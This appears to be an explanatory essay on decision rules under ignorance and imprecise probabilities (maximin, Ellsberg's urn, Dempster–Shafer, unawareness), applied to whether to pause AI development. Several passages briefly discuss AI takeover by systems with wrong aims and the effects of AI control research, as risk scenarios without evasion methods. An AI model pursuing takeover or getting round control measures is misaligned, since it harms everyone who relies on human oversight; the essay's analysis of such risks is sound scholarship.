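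The drawback of this solution is that the agent may be indifferent between an act and one that weakly dominates it. With infinitely many states, the agent can even be indifferent between an act and one that is better in every state. *Characterizing cautious choice* (Mosquera, Borm and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which both acts and states are numbered by the positive and negative whole numbers. The payoff of act a in state s is arctan(a − s), which rises with a − s but stays between −π/2 and π/2. Act 2 is therefore better than act 1 in every state. But each act's payoff gets arbitrarily close to −π/2 as s increases, so maximin ranks the acts equally and violates strict dominance.

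Mosquera and colleagues accept this result. They think a cautious agent aims to avoid disasters rather than get the best outcome, and two acts can expose her to the same disaster even if one is better everywhere. This explains why she might focus on the worst case, but not why she should refuse an improvement elsewhere that has no downside.

### Giving up splitting invariance

The Laplace rule and leximin avoid the contradiction at the second table. Before the split, both rank x and y equally. After the split, y's payoffs total 5 and x's total 4, so the Laplace rule prefers y. Leximin also prefers y, because y's second-worst payoff is now 2 and x's is 1. Both rules respect weak dominance and rank z above x, but their advice depends on how the agent divides the states.

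Maskin shows how closely these two rules are related. He uses the condition that adding a state in which all the available acts have equally good outcomes shouldn't affect the choice. Maximin violates this condition because it ranks (2, 2) above (1, 3), but ranks them equally if we add a state in which both acts yield 0.

If utilities are measured with lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed, this condition singles out the Laplace rule when combined with ordering, menu independence, weak dominance, continuity, symmetry and the scale condition. (Maskin's statement of the theorem leaves out the scale condition, but his proof relies on it.)

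Maskin finds it a bit odd, though, to base a theory that rejects probabilities on utilities that come from probabilistic axioms. He therefore also considers an agent whose choices depend only on how she ranks the outcomes. He drops continuity and the scale condition, and derives either leximin or leximax, which compares the best outcomes first instead of the worst. If the agent ever chooses an act whose best outcome is worse than that of an act she rejects, she must be using leximin. This result assumes either infinitely many grades of outcome or a weakened form of splitting invariance.

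So an agent who takes this way out still has to decide whether the distances between utilities matter. She averages payoffs if they do and compares worst outcomes first if they don't. Leximin also violates continuity. It ranks (1/n, 3) above (0, 4) for every positive whole number n, but it ranks the limit, (0, 3), below (0, 4).

### Giving up menu independence

Minimax regret violates menu independence, and it also fails another of the theorem's conditions. In the table with three acts, x, y and z each have a largest regret of 1, so the rule ranks them equally, which violates weak dominance.

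An agent can satisfy the other four conditions by merging any states across which each available act's payoff stays the same, and then applying the Laplace rule. When only x and y are available, she merges s₂′ and s₂″ and ranks the two acts equally. If z is also available, she keeps those states separate, because z yields 2 in one and 1 in the other. The payoffs then total 4 for x and 5 each for y and z, so she prefers y to x.

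The number of states no longer depends on how someone describes the problem, but it does depend on which acts are available, so other people can manipulate this rule just as they can manipulate minimax regret.

### Giving up transitivity or completeness

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied the protective criterion in 1988. To compare two acts, the agent ignores the states where their payoffs are equal and applies maximin to the rest. The criterion satisfies weak dominance and isn't affected by splitting, but it violates transitivity. In the table with three acts, x and y differ in every state and both have a worst payoff of 1, so they tie. Acts y and z differ in s₁ and s₂″, where each has a worst payoff of 1, so they also tie. But x and z differ only in s₂′, where z is better, so z ranks above x.

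Someone could try to exploit this agent by offering to swap her z for y, then y for x, and finally x for z with a fee of 0.1 that she pays only in s₂′. She prefers the last swap to keeping x, and ends up with (2, 1.9, 1), which is weakly dominated by the act she started with. However, she is indifferent between the acts in each of the first two swaps, so she can refuse them. Her strict preferences never form a cycle. A fee in every state would also deter her, because it would lower her worst payoff.

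She might instead be unable to compare x and y at all. The proof would then fail at the first step, where symmetry requires indifference. Gustafsson sees no rational basis for this inability, because any advantage of one act is matched by an equal advantage of the other.

But if an ignorant agent is indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 2), then by weak dominance and transitivity she must prefer (2.01, 1) to (1, 2). Like the detective with her two suspects, she has no idea which state is true, so she might reasonably say that an extra 0.01 in one state isn't enough reason to prefer the first option.

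The economist Klaus Nehring developed a theory of this kind in *A Theory of Rational Choice under Complete Ignorance* (2000). His agent's preferences leave many pairs of acts unranked, and a separate rule determines what she chooses from a given menu. The rule resembles a fair bargain in which each state is a player with its own interests, much like Savage's banquet committee. It settles choices that her preferences leave open, but the result can depend on which other acts are available.

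### What the theorem says about rational choice

Gustafsson's defence of the Laplace rule against the splitting objection works only if a plausible rule must rank all acts in line with weak dominance. An agent making a choice may not need such a ranking. She can discard every weakly dominated act on the menu and apply maximin to the rest. If x, y and z are available, she discards x and may choose either y or z.

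This procedure never selects a weakly dominated act from a finite menu, and splitting a state doesn't affect it. It also meets a weaker form of menu independence, because adding an act never makes a rejected act acceptable. But it violates the full condition. When only acts x and y are available, both are acceptable, but adding z makes x unacceptable while y stays acceptable. This violation seems minor, since z gives the agent a good reason to reject x.

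So Binmore can still object that the Laplace rule is sensitive to splitting, as long as he asks for a method of choosing rather than a complete ranking. But meeting these conditions doesn't make the procedure wise. Neither accepting nor refusing the deal with the plastic bag dominates the other, so an agent who follows the procedure still turns down the million pounds.

The theorem also depends on the agent's ignorance. Suppose she gives s₁ and s₂ a probability of 1/2 each, and each half of s₂ a probability of 1/4. The expected utilities are then 1.5 for x, 1.5 for y and 1.75 for z. She is indifferent between x and y both before and after the split, and she prefers z to x, as weak dominance requires. Symmetry doesn't apply to y and z because s₁ is more likely than s₂″, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

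Chernoff's theorem of 1954 suggests that this is no accident. Chernoff started from a set of conditions that don't refer to ignorance, including weak dominance and versions of menu independence and the mixture and bonus conditions. He showed that an agent who meets them all can choose only acts that maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The theorem doesn't determine those probabilities unless she also treats the states symmetrically, in which case they must be equal.

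## What if the agent can narrow the probabilities but not fix them?

Most evidence narrows a probability without fixing it. The driver, for example, puts the chance of a closed pass between 5 and 40 per cent. A set of probabilities can represent her opinion by including every probability assignment that is consistent with her evidence. Philosophers call such opinions imprecise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists statistics and the psychology of reasoning among the fields that use imprecise probabilities.

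### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument that one probability assignment isn't enough is a thought experiment Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random, and a winning bet is worth 30 units of utility.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 0 | 0 |
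| Black | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet the same people prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". They know that 30 balls win for red and 60 for "black or yellow", whereas anywhere from none to 60 could win for black. In both choices they prefer the bet with known odds, a pattern called ambiguity aversion.

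No single probability assignment fits both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers red to black must think red more likely than black. If she also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then p(black) + p(yellow) is greater than p(red) + p(yellow), so she must think black more likely than red.

The choices also violate Savage's axiom P2. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so this amount shouldn't affect their ranking, but raising it from 0 to 30 reverses people's preference.

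Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite a survey of 39 experiments of this type, in which slightly more than half of the subjects, on average, were ambiguity averse. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think ambiguity aversion is a mistake.

### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that makes sense of the usual choices. For each act, the agent works out the expected utility under every probability assignment p in her set C and keeps the lowest figure:

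V(a) = min over p in C of EU(a, p)

She then chooses the act with the highest V. In Ellsberg's urn, red has probability 1/3, black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest.

| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 10 |
| Black | 0 | 20 |
| Red or yellow | 10 | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 20 | 20 |

The rule ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", as Ellsberg expected. It is the same as maximising expected utility when the set contains only one assignment, and the same as ordinary maximin when the set contains every possible assignment, including those that give the worst state a probability of 1.

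Evidence can therefore make the agent less timid. With a chance of closure between 5 and 40 per cent, taking the pass has an expected utility between 6 and 9.5. The first driver still takes the valley road, which is worth 8 to her. The second driver values the valley road at only 3, so she takes the pass, which she would have avoided under ordinary maximin.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, warns against reading the set in the formula as a description of what the agent believes, because agents with different sets can make the same choices. Suppose one agent considers the whole range for black, from 0 to 2/3, and gives a weight of 1/4 to each bet's highest expected utility and 3/4 to its lowest, as in the Hurwicz rule. She values black at 5 and "red or yellow" at 15. A maxmin agent whose range for black runs only from 1/6 to 1/2 assigns the same values, and the two agents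 agree about every other bet on this urn. An observer can't tell from their choices which of them is more uncertain and which is more pessimistic.

An agent can also remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin. If she bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails, her chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. For a maxmin agent, this plan is as good as betting on red.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested a similar hedge in an experiment. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 balls that were green or yellow in an unknown proportion. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow to win $10. Before seeing two draws from the unknown urn, they had to say how they would bet after each possible result. Thirteen of the 27 subjects planned to bet on whichever colour came up twice, and on white if the two draws differed.

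But "green then yellow" is exactly as likely as "yellow then green", whatever the urn contains. Someone who bets on green after one of these results and on yellow after the other wins half of those bets, while betting on white wins 49 per cent. The subjects' plan does worse for every urn that contains both colours. Of the 27 subjects, 18 chose plans that another plan dominated in this way. Maxmin expected utility and most related rules can't explain these choices.

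The sample is small, and the hedge is harder to spot than anything in Ellsberg's urn. Still, 17 subjects bet on white after both mixed results, and 15 of them said they would also have chosen white with no draws. The same habit probably explains both choices, so maxmin seems to describe that habit poorly even where it predicts the bet correctly.

### Better under every probability

Maxmin ranks every pair of acts. A more cautious agent might prefer one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability assignment in her set. Under this unanimity rule, the second driver prefers the pass, because its expected utility is at least 6 and the valley road's is 3. The first driver has no preference, because the pass's expected utility is above the valley road's 8 under some of her probabilities and below it under others.

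The unanimity rule extends dominance. If the set contains every possible probability assignment, it includes those that make a single state certain, so one act can be better under all of them only if it is better in every state, which is strict dominance. As the agent learns more and removes assignments from the set, an act has to be better under fewer of them, so she can compare more acts.

Nehring states a theorem, essentially due to the economist Truman Bewley and the statistician Peter Walley, that explains where such sets come from. Suppose the agent's comparisons are transitive and respect dominance, and mixing two acts with the same third act never changes how she compares them. She may still leave many pairs of acts unranked. Then there is exactly one closed, convex set of probabilities such that she considers one act at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least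 as high under every probability in the set.

When the probabilities in the agent's set rank two acts differently, the unanimity rule treats the acts as incomparable, not equally good, so a small improvement to one may not make it better than the other. In Ellsberg's urn, the bets on red and black are incomparable under this rule. They remain incomparable if the prize for black rises from 30 to 33, because black's expected utility then ranges from 0 to 22, while red's is still 10.

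An agent who can't compare her options still has to choose one. A rule associated with Isaac Levi permits any act that is best under at least one probability assignment in the set. Suppose, in the table with acts a₁ to a₄, that the agent knows only that each state has a probability of at least 10 per cent. Acts a₁, a₂ and a₃ are each best under some assignment, so the rule permits all three. It rules out a₄, even though no single act beats a₄ under every assignment. The unanimity rule also rejects a₄ if the agent can choose the coin toss between a₁ and a₃, because the coin toss weakly dominates a₄.

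These rules allow the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn but don't recommend them, since an agent could just as well choose black and "red or yellow". Nehring thinks reason can narrow such choices further, and illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager. A secular life yields 0 if there is no god and −10 if there is one. A life in a particular faith yields −1 if there is no god, 9 if that faith's god exists and −11 if a rival god does. The agent, Blaise, has no idea which god exists, if any. Each faith is better than a secular life if its own god is likely enough, so no faith is worse under every probability.

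But Blaise has no more reason to pick one faith than another, so his choice among them would in effect be random. With m faiths, a random choice gives him an expected utility of −11 + 20/m if some god exists. With more than 20 faiths, that is below −10, so a secular life beats a random faith whether or not there is a god. Nehring concludes that Blaise should lead a secular life. The argument would no longer apply if a repressive government allowed only one faith, so Nehring's recommendation depends on the menu of options. He accepts this because he thinks an agent who has no further judgements about which option is better should look for the one she can best defend from that menu.

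### Belief and Plausibility

A range of probabilities can also show an audience how much of an estimate rests on evidence. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends giving ranges for AI risk, where it considers ignorance a bigger problem than randomness. Its example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a fair six-sided die, and only one of them has a star. The evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which is its Belief, because you know of one starred side in six. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap of 3/6 measures your ignorance about those three sides. You might estimate the probability as 1/3, the share of seen sides with a star, but the evidence only shows that it lies between 1/6 and 4/6.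 If you turn over an unseen side and find it blank, Plausibility falls to 3/6 and the gap shrinks to 2/6. Once you have seen every side, Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability.

The terms come from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, and Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, give the general definitions. The evidence assigns weights that add up to 1, and a weight may go to a group of possibilities without being divided among them. For the die, "star" gets 1/6, "no star" gets 2/6, and "star or no star" gets the remaining 3/6. The Belief in a claim is the total weight on groups that guarantee it, and its Plausibility is the total weight on groups that are compatible with it:

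Plausibility(A) = 1 − Belief(not A)

In Ellsberg's urn, red has a Belief and a Plausibility of 1/3, while black has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 2/3. A maxmin agent values each bet at its Belief multiplied by the prize.

Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. One has a Belief of 9 per cent and a Plausibility of 11 per cent, and the other has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 60 per cent. A policymaker who asks only for a probability can't tell them apart, so CSET suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it. The die example makes the method look better than it is, because the ways AI might turn out can't be counted like the sides of a die. The weights are therefore expert judgements, and an analyst can be overconfident about the gap between Belief and Plausibility just as she can about a probability.

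### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

An agent that uses a set of probabilities still needs a list of states, and that list may omit possibilities that matter. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), part of a sequence on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this problem to people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. The effects they care about stretch so far ahead that they have never conceived of most of the relevant futures.

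DiGiovanni gives the agent a list of broad hypotheses, such as "AI systems with the wrong aims take over", and adds a catch-all for everything the agent hasn't thought of. Each hypothesis covers many possible worlds of very different value, and the agent has no precise way to weigh them. So she calculates the expected value of each strategy under every weighting her evidence allows, and compares strategies by the unanimity rule.

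He argues that these weightings will nearly always disagree. The possibilities people think of are a biased sample, because they depend on what people find interesting, whom they talk to and whether they like taking action. Nobody knows the direction of the overall bias. Dividing the hypotheses more finely doesn't help enough, because the finer categories still contain scenarios that favour opposite strategies.

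One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on AI control, meaning ways to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. This research could make an AI takeover less likely, or it could make companies complacent or speed up the development of AI. DiGiovanni lets the effect on the probability of takeover range from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 1. He says he made these numbers up, and that this illustrates his point that nobody has grounds for more exact ones. With ranges like these, the research is better than doing nothing under some weightings and worse under others. The altruist should then suspend judgement about which is better overall, though she may have other reasons to choose.

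The argument depends on how wide the ranges are. Under the unanimity rule, a single weighting on which the research does harm is enough to block the comparison, so DiGiovanni has to show that such a weighting is reasonable and not just conceivable. He quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities contains an assignment on which work against AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they underestimate how easily such work could backfire, a disagreement that made-up ranges can't settle.

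### Agents that don't learn

Suspending judgement is riskier if the agent treats it as a reason to do nothing. *The Learning Trap* tests this with simulated agents. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and its code for a forum competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, and the person who submitted it reports reproducing the results.

At each of 500 steps, an agent could carry out one of ten projects or take a safe option worth 0. The agent didn't know the projects' values, and about half were harmful. It could learn about a project only by carrying it out, and the information it got was noisy. One agent was a precise Bayesian, which starts with a single probability distribution and updates it as evidence arrives. Two others used sets of distributions. One of these took the safe option unless a project's lowest estimated value was above 0, and the other picked at random among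 the options that no other option clearly beat.

Over 300 runs, the precise Bayesian earned about 661 on average and the free-picking agent about 670, a difference too small to be meaningful. An agent that knew the true values from the start would have averaged about 770. The agent that defaulted to safety never acted and earned 0. Its rules guaranteed this, because its estimates for every project initially ranged from −1.5 to 1.5. No project had a lowest estimate above 0, so the agent never tried one and its estimates never changed.

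The essay concedes that the result depends on feedback. In another test, where agents made a single choice and never saw its consequences, a precise best guess did no better than a coin toss. The essay argues that altruists aren't in this position by comparing staying in a familiar field, which yields 1 per step, with trying an unfamiliar one. The new field yields 2 per step with probability p. Otherwise the agent loses 50 once and returns to the familiar field. Over T steps, trying the new field is better if p exceeds 51/(T + 51), which is 0.34 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 500. With 500 steps, an agent who knows only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore try the new field, whichever probability in that range is correct.

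DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He also pointed out that altruists don't know T. If T could be anything from 100 to 500, and p could be as low as 0.15, the probabilities again give conflicting verdicts. Discovering some new considerations is also much easier than discovering all the ones that could reverse the verdict. The simulation therefore counts against treating inaction as the safe choice where an agent can learn from acting, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn about the far future this way.

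Caution can leave an agent worse off even when its choices don't affect what information it receives. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis simulated players betting on a coin with an unknown bias. In each of 1,000 games, the players saw four tosses and could then bet on the fifth. A ticket that paid 1 for heads had a random price between 0 and 1, and a ticket for tails cost 1 minus that price.

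After n tosses with h heads, the standard Bayesian player estimated the chance of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2). The players with sets used a range of estimates:

from (h + 1)/(n + 100) to (h + 99)/(n + 100)

Suppose 24 of the first 25 tosses land heads. The standard player's estimate for heads is 0.93, and the estimates in the set range from 0.2 to 0.984. If a ticket for heads costs 0.55, the standard player buys it. A maxmin player buys neither that ticket nor one for tails, because the heads ticket could be worth only 0.2 and the tails ticket could be an even worse buy. A narrower set, with 10 in place of 100 and 9 in place of 99, would give a range from 0.71 to 0.94, and she would buy the ticket for heads.

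Radzvilas and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma, because a player with a wider set of probabilities represents ignorance better but learns more slowly. The standard player earned more on average, across coins of different bias, than the players with sets did under any of the nine decision rules they tried. The standard player also ended up with a net loss less often, since the cautious players gave up early winnings that could have covered later losses.

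The comparison with Dempster–Shafer theory used a similar set of rules, and maxmin players earned the least. Players who picked at random whenever no option clearly beat the others earned about as little and made net losses far more often than anyone else. Random picking worked in *The Learning Trap* because players learned from each pick, but here they saw every toss whatever they picked. Dempster's method of combining evidence narrowed the probability range slightly faster, to between 0.206 and 0.976 in the example, but did not detectably increase profit.

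In the extreme case, the agent learns nothing from the tosses because its set represents complete ignorance by including every initial opinion, however resistant to evidence. Any run of tosses leaves some of those opinions almost unchanged, so the range of probabilities stays at 0 to 1.

The standard player did well partly because of its starting point. A Bayesian with a single stubborn opinion, corresponding to the top of the range above, would still put the chance of heads at 0.79 after 25 tails in a row. The players also knew that the tosses were independent and the bias fixed, which people facing a new technology don't know. The results may also differ when agents interact. *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* (Galeazzi and Rich, 2025) simulated natural selection among agents with different decision rules. Agents with sets of probabilities did better in games against others than in choices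 made alone, and in games that rewarded coordination, they could do far better than agents who maximised expected utility.

### Changed plans and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that ambiguity aversion looks reasonable only in single choices. Suppose a maxmin agent facing Ellsberg's urn wins if the ball is yellow, and otherwise wins only if she has correctly named its colour as red or black. Naming black gives her the bet "black or yellow", worth 20, and naming red gives her "red or yellow", worth 10, so she plans to name black.

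Before she names a colour, someone tells her that the ball isn't yellow. She updates each probability assignment in her set, so the chance of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected utility of naming red is 10 and that of naming black is 0, so she names red. She has abandoned her plan, although she knew from the start that the ball might not be yellow.

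If she foresees this, she would rather not know. Without the news, she stays with black and has a guaranteed expected utility of 20. With it, she will switch to red, which she values at 10 before hearing the news, so she would give up as much as 10 units to avoid free information. An agent with a single probability assignment never has a reason to do this, because news changes her plan only if the new choice is better by her own estimate.

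The agent could instead force herself to stick to the plan, but then her choice depends on a sunk cost. Suppose she had to pay in advance for the prize on yellow. If she paid, she planned to name black. If she didn't, she was only choosing between red and black, and she planned to name red. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the payment can no longer affect what she wins, yet it determines which colour she names. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who saw these consequences would be embarrassed by their original choices. They suspect that people avoid unknown odds because, outside the laboratory, whoever offers a bet may have rigged it.

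Nehring agrees that models of ambiguity aversion haven't shown the usual choices to be rational. But he notes that one could instead start from the premise that ambiguity aversion is rational and conclude that agents may have to accept trouble with plans and information. He proposes keeping the set of probabilities and replacing maxmin with the unanimity rule. Under any one assignment, black is a better choice than red after the news exactly when it was better before, so updating each assignment separately never reverses a preference that holds under all of them. Paying to avoid free information is also never the better choice under all of them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exempt this approach from their criticism.

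The drawback of this reply is that the agent no longer prefers red to black in the first place. The reply therefore doesn't provide a rule that makes ambiguity aversion rational over time, and Bradley argues in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* that three more recent proposals also struggle to provide one.

Incomparability can also lead to a sure loss. An agent who holds a ticket for red may swap it for a ticket for black, since she can't compare them. She may then pay 1 unit to swap back, because black is also incomparable with red minus 1. The unanimity rule allows both swaps, but they leave her with her original ticket and 1 unit less. She can avoid the loss by refusing to swap for anything worse than a ticket she has already held. But then her choice between the same two options depends on which ticket she held earlier, much as the maxmin agent's choice of colour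 depended on what she had already paid.

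## Do these rules favour restraint in developing AI?

In March 2023 many AI researchers signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers and governments face a similar choice whenever a more capable system becomes possible. The table simplifies this choice, using invented payoffs to show how the rules work.

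| | Unsafe AI | Safe AI | A careless rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | 50 | −20 |
| Pause | 20 | 30 | −100 |

If a system built now would be unsafe, a pause gives researchers time to find out, but if it would be safe, a pause only delays the benefits. If a careless rival is close behind, pausing lets the rival take the lead, while proceeding means rushing to stay ahead.

Someone who thinks only about whether the technology is safe would leave out the rival. The recommendations with and without that column are:

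| | Without the rival | With the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | pause (20 against −100) | tie (−100 each) |
| Minimax regret | pause (20 against 120) | pause (80 against 120) |
| Laplace | pause (25 against −25) | pause (−16.7 against −23.3) |
| Hurwicz | pause, unless α is above 6/7 | proceed, for any α above 0 |

Without the rival, only a very optimistic agent proceeds. With the rival included, both acts have the same worst outcome, so the Hurwicz rule compares only the best ones, 50 and 30. Leximin breaks maximin's tie in favour of the pause, because the second-worst outcome is 20 for pausing and −20 for proceeding. But the tie depends on finer differences between catastrophes than anyone can measure. If being overtaken during a pause were worth −101, maximin would recommend proceeding, and at −99 it would recommend the pause.

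The rival column also hides a question, since the developer's own system could be safe or unsafe when a rival is close. Here is a fuller table:

| | Unsafe AI, no rival | Safe AI, no rival | Unsafe AI, rival close | Safe AI, rival close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | 50 | −100 | 40 |
| Pause | 20 | 30 | −100 | −100 |

Maximin still ranks the two options equally, but minimax regret, leximin and the Laplace rule now all favour proceeding, even though the developer has learned nothing new about AI. The largest regret is 120 for proceeding and 140 for pausing, and the averages are −27.5 for proceeding and −37.5 for pausing. The shorter table used −20 as a compromise between −100 and 40, which is their expected value only if the chance of an unsafe system is 3/7. So the shorter table implicitly assumed a probability, although it was meant for someone who doesn't have one.

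As with the chemical works, the states have to be independent of the choice. A pause makes a rival more likely to overtake, so the state should be "a rival is close" rather than "a rival overtakes", because whether a rival is close is already true or false before the developer decides. An agreement that bound every serious developer would remove the rival columns and restore the strong case for a pause. Decision rules can't be used to determine whether such an agreement is politically possible.

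### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

The precautionary principle is the view that a serious possible harm can justify protective measures before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes two versions. On the weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions. On the strong version, if we can't rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. Critics object that the strong version lacks a justification, is vague, and ignores the risks of precautions.

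Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, tried to answer such complaints by limiting the precautionary principle to cases where maximin is sensible. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, the extra $50 is hardly worth the risk.

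Gardiner adopts Rawls's three conditions for maximin (no reliable probabilities, little interest in further gains, and alternatives with unacceptable worst outcomes). He adds that the threat must be credible, so that far-fetched disasters don't count. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met these conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crops example now looks badly dated, which is a reason for caution when applying the conditions to a new technology.

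AI only partly meets the condition about probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. But he also thinks that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range. That range can change which choice is better. In the table without the rival, proceeding has the higher expected utility if the chance of an unsafe system is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. If the range were 1 to 5 per cent, proceeding would have the higher expected utility throughout, although maximin would still recommend the pause. If the range were 5 to 40 per cent, the lowest expected utility would be −10 for proceeding and 26 for pausing, so maxmin expected utility would favour the pause.

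The threat is credible enough for Gardiner's purposes. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, cite a survey in which 36 per cent of AI researchers agreed, at least weakly, that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war within a century. This makes the possibility hard to dismiss, though the figure is not a probability of disaster. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already assigned it a low probability.

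The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein thinks that removing AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Supporters of a pause can answer that it would only delay these gains. That is a fair reply for a short pause, though some people would die waiting for a cure, but it doesn't work for a permanent ban.

Human extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but Rawls's condition, which concerns the alternatives to the cautious act, supports maximin only if the cautious act itself avoids such outcomes. A pause does not avoid them if it lets a careless rival take over. Winter and Bullock (2026) add in *Radical Optionality* that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so doing without it could also be catastrophic. Gardiner's principle therefore gives its clearest support to a short pause that rivals also observe.

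### The size of the danger and the cost of caution

Sunstein's main complaint about maximin is that it ignores what precautions cost. Suppose that a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would rule it out. Or suppose that a society faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to remove. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on a few of them and have nothing left for harms that are bad but not catastrophic, even those with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Precautions can also create new dangers whose probabilities are also unknown.

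He doesn't accept the economists' objection that maximin assumes an infinite aversion to risk, because it presupposes probabilities that the chooser doesn't have.

Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much one gives up by avoiding the worse one. An official can often answer both questions without probabilities. This approach resembles minimax regret, which would allow the new technology in his example because banning it could forgo $2 billion, while allowing it could lose only $10 million. But he considers strong precautions reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and waiting for more information would be imprudent, even if the precautions later turn out to have been excessive.

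The philosopher Huw Price worries about the opposite mistake, which is dismissing a serious risk too readily. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss present risks instead. Price (2023) replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Hospitals follow this principle when they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on people who want to set aside a risk to everyone, and they need to be extremely sure they are right.

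Price illustrates the required standard with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk nearer to one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price treats this figure as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten humanity.

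His principle follows from ordinary expected utility. In the table without the rival, let an unsafe system cost D units instead of 100. Pausing then has the higher expected utility if the chance of an unsafe system is above

20 / (D + 40)

This threshold is about 14 per cent when D is 100, 1.9 per cent when D is 1,000 and 0.2 per cent when D is 10,000.

Buchak would set the threshold even lower. She argues that when officials don't know the risk attitudes of the people they are choosing for, they should presume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. With the cautious function R(p) = p² from her theory of risk, the threshold for D = 100 falls from 14.3 to 7.4 per cent. Unlike maximin, her rule allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the danger, but it requires probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) nonetheless argues that this kind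 of caution supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity aversion does.

Price and Sunstein disagree less than their tone suggests, because Price is concerned with which risks to take seriously and Sunstein with what to do about them. Taking a risk seriously can mean paying for research and tests without stopping development. The low bar for taking a risk seriously also applies to every catastrophe, including one that a careless rival causes. If both −100s in the three-state table become −D, then as D grows the choice depends increasingly on whether an unsafe system is more likely than a rival that overtakes, which a completely ignorant agent cannot judge.

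### Could safety measures make failure worse?

A developer could also keep building and add safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer a surprising argument against this. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling in the end. Without it she breaks a few bones, and with it she may die, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has the same form:

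- AI safety will fail at some point, in an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
- Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, though they find it hard to refute.

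An optimist would deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous. Their answer is stronger if the damage from a failure grows quickly over time. Suppose that without safety measures an early failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people, while with them any failure would come later and kill a million. The measures then reduce expected deaths only if they cut the chance of failure below 1 per cent. If the later failure would kill 100,000, a chance below 10 per cent is enough.

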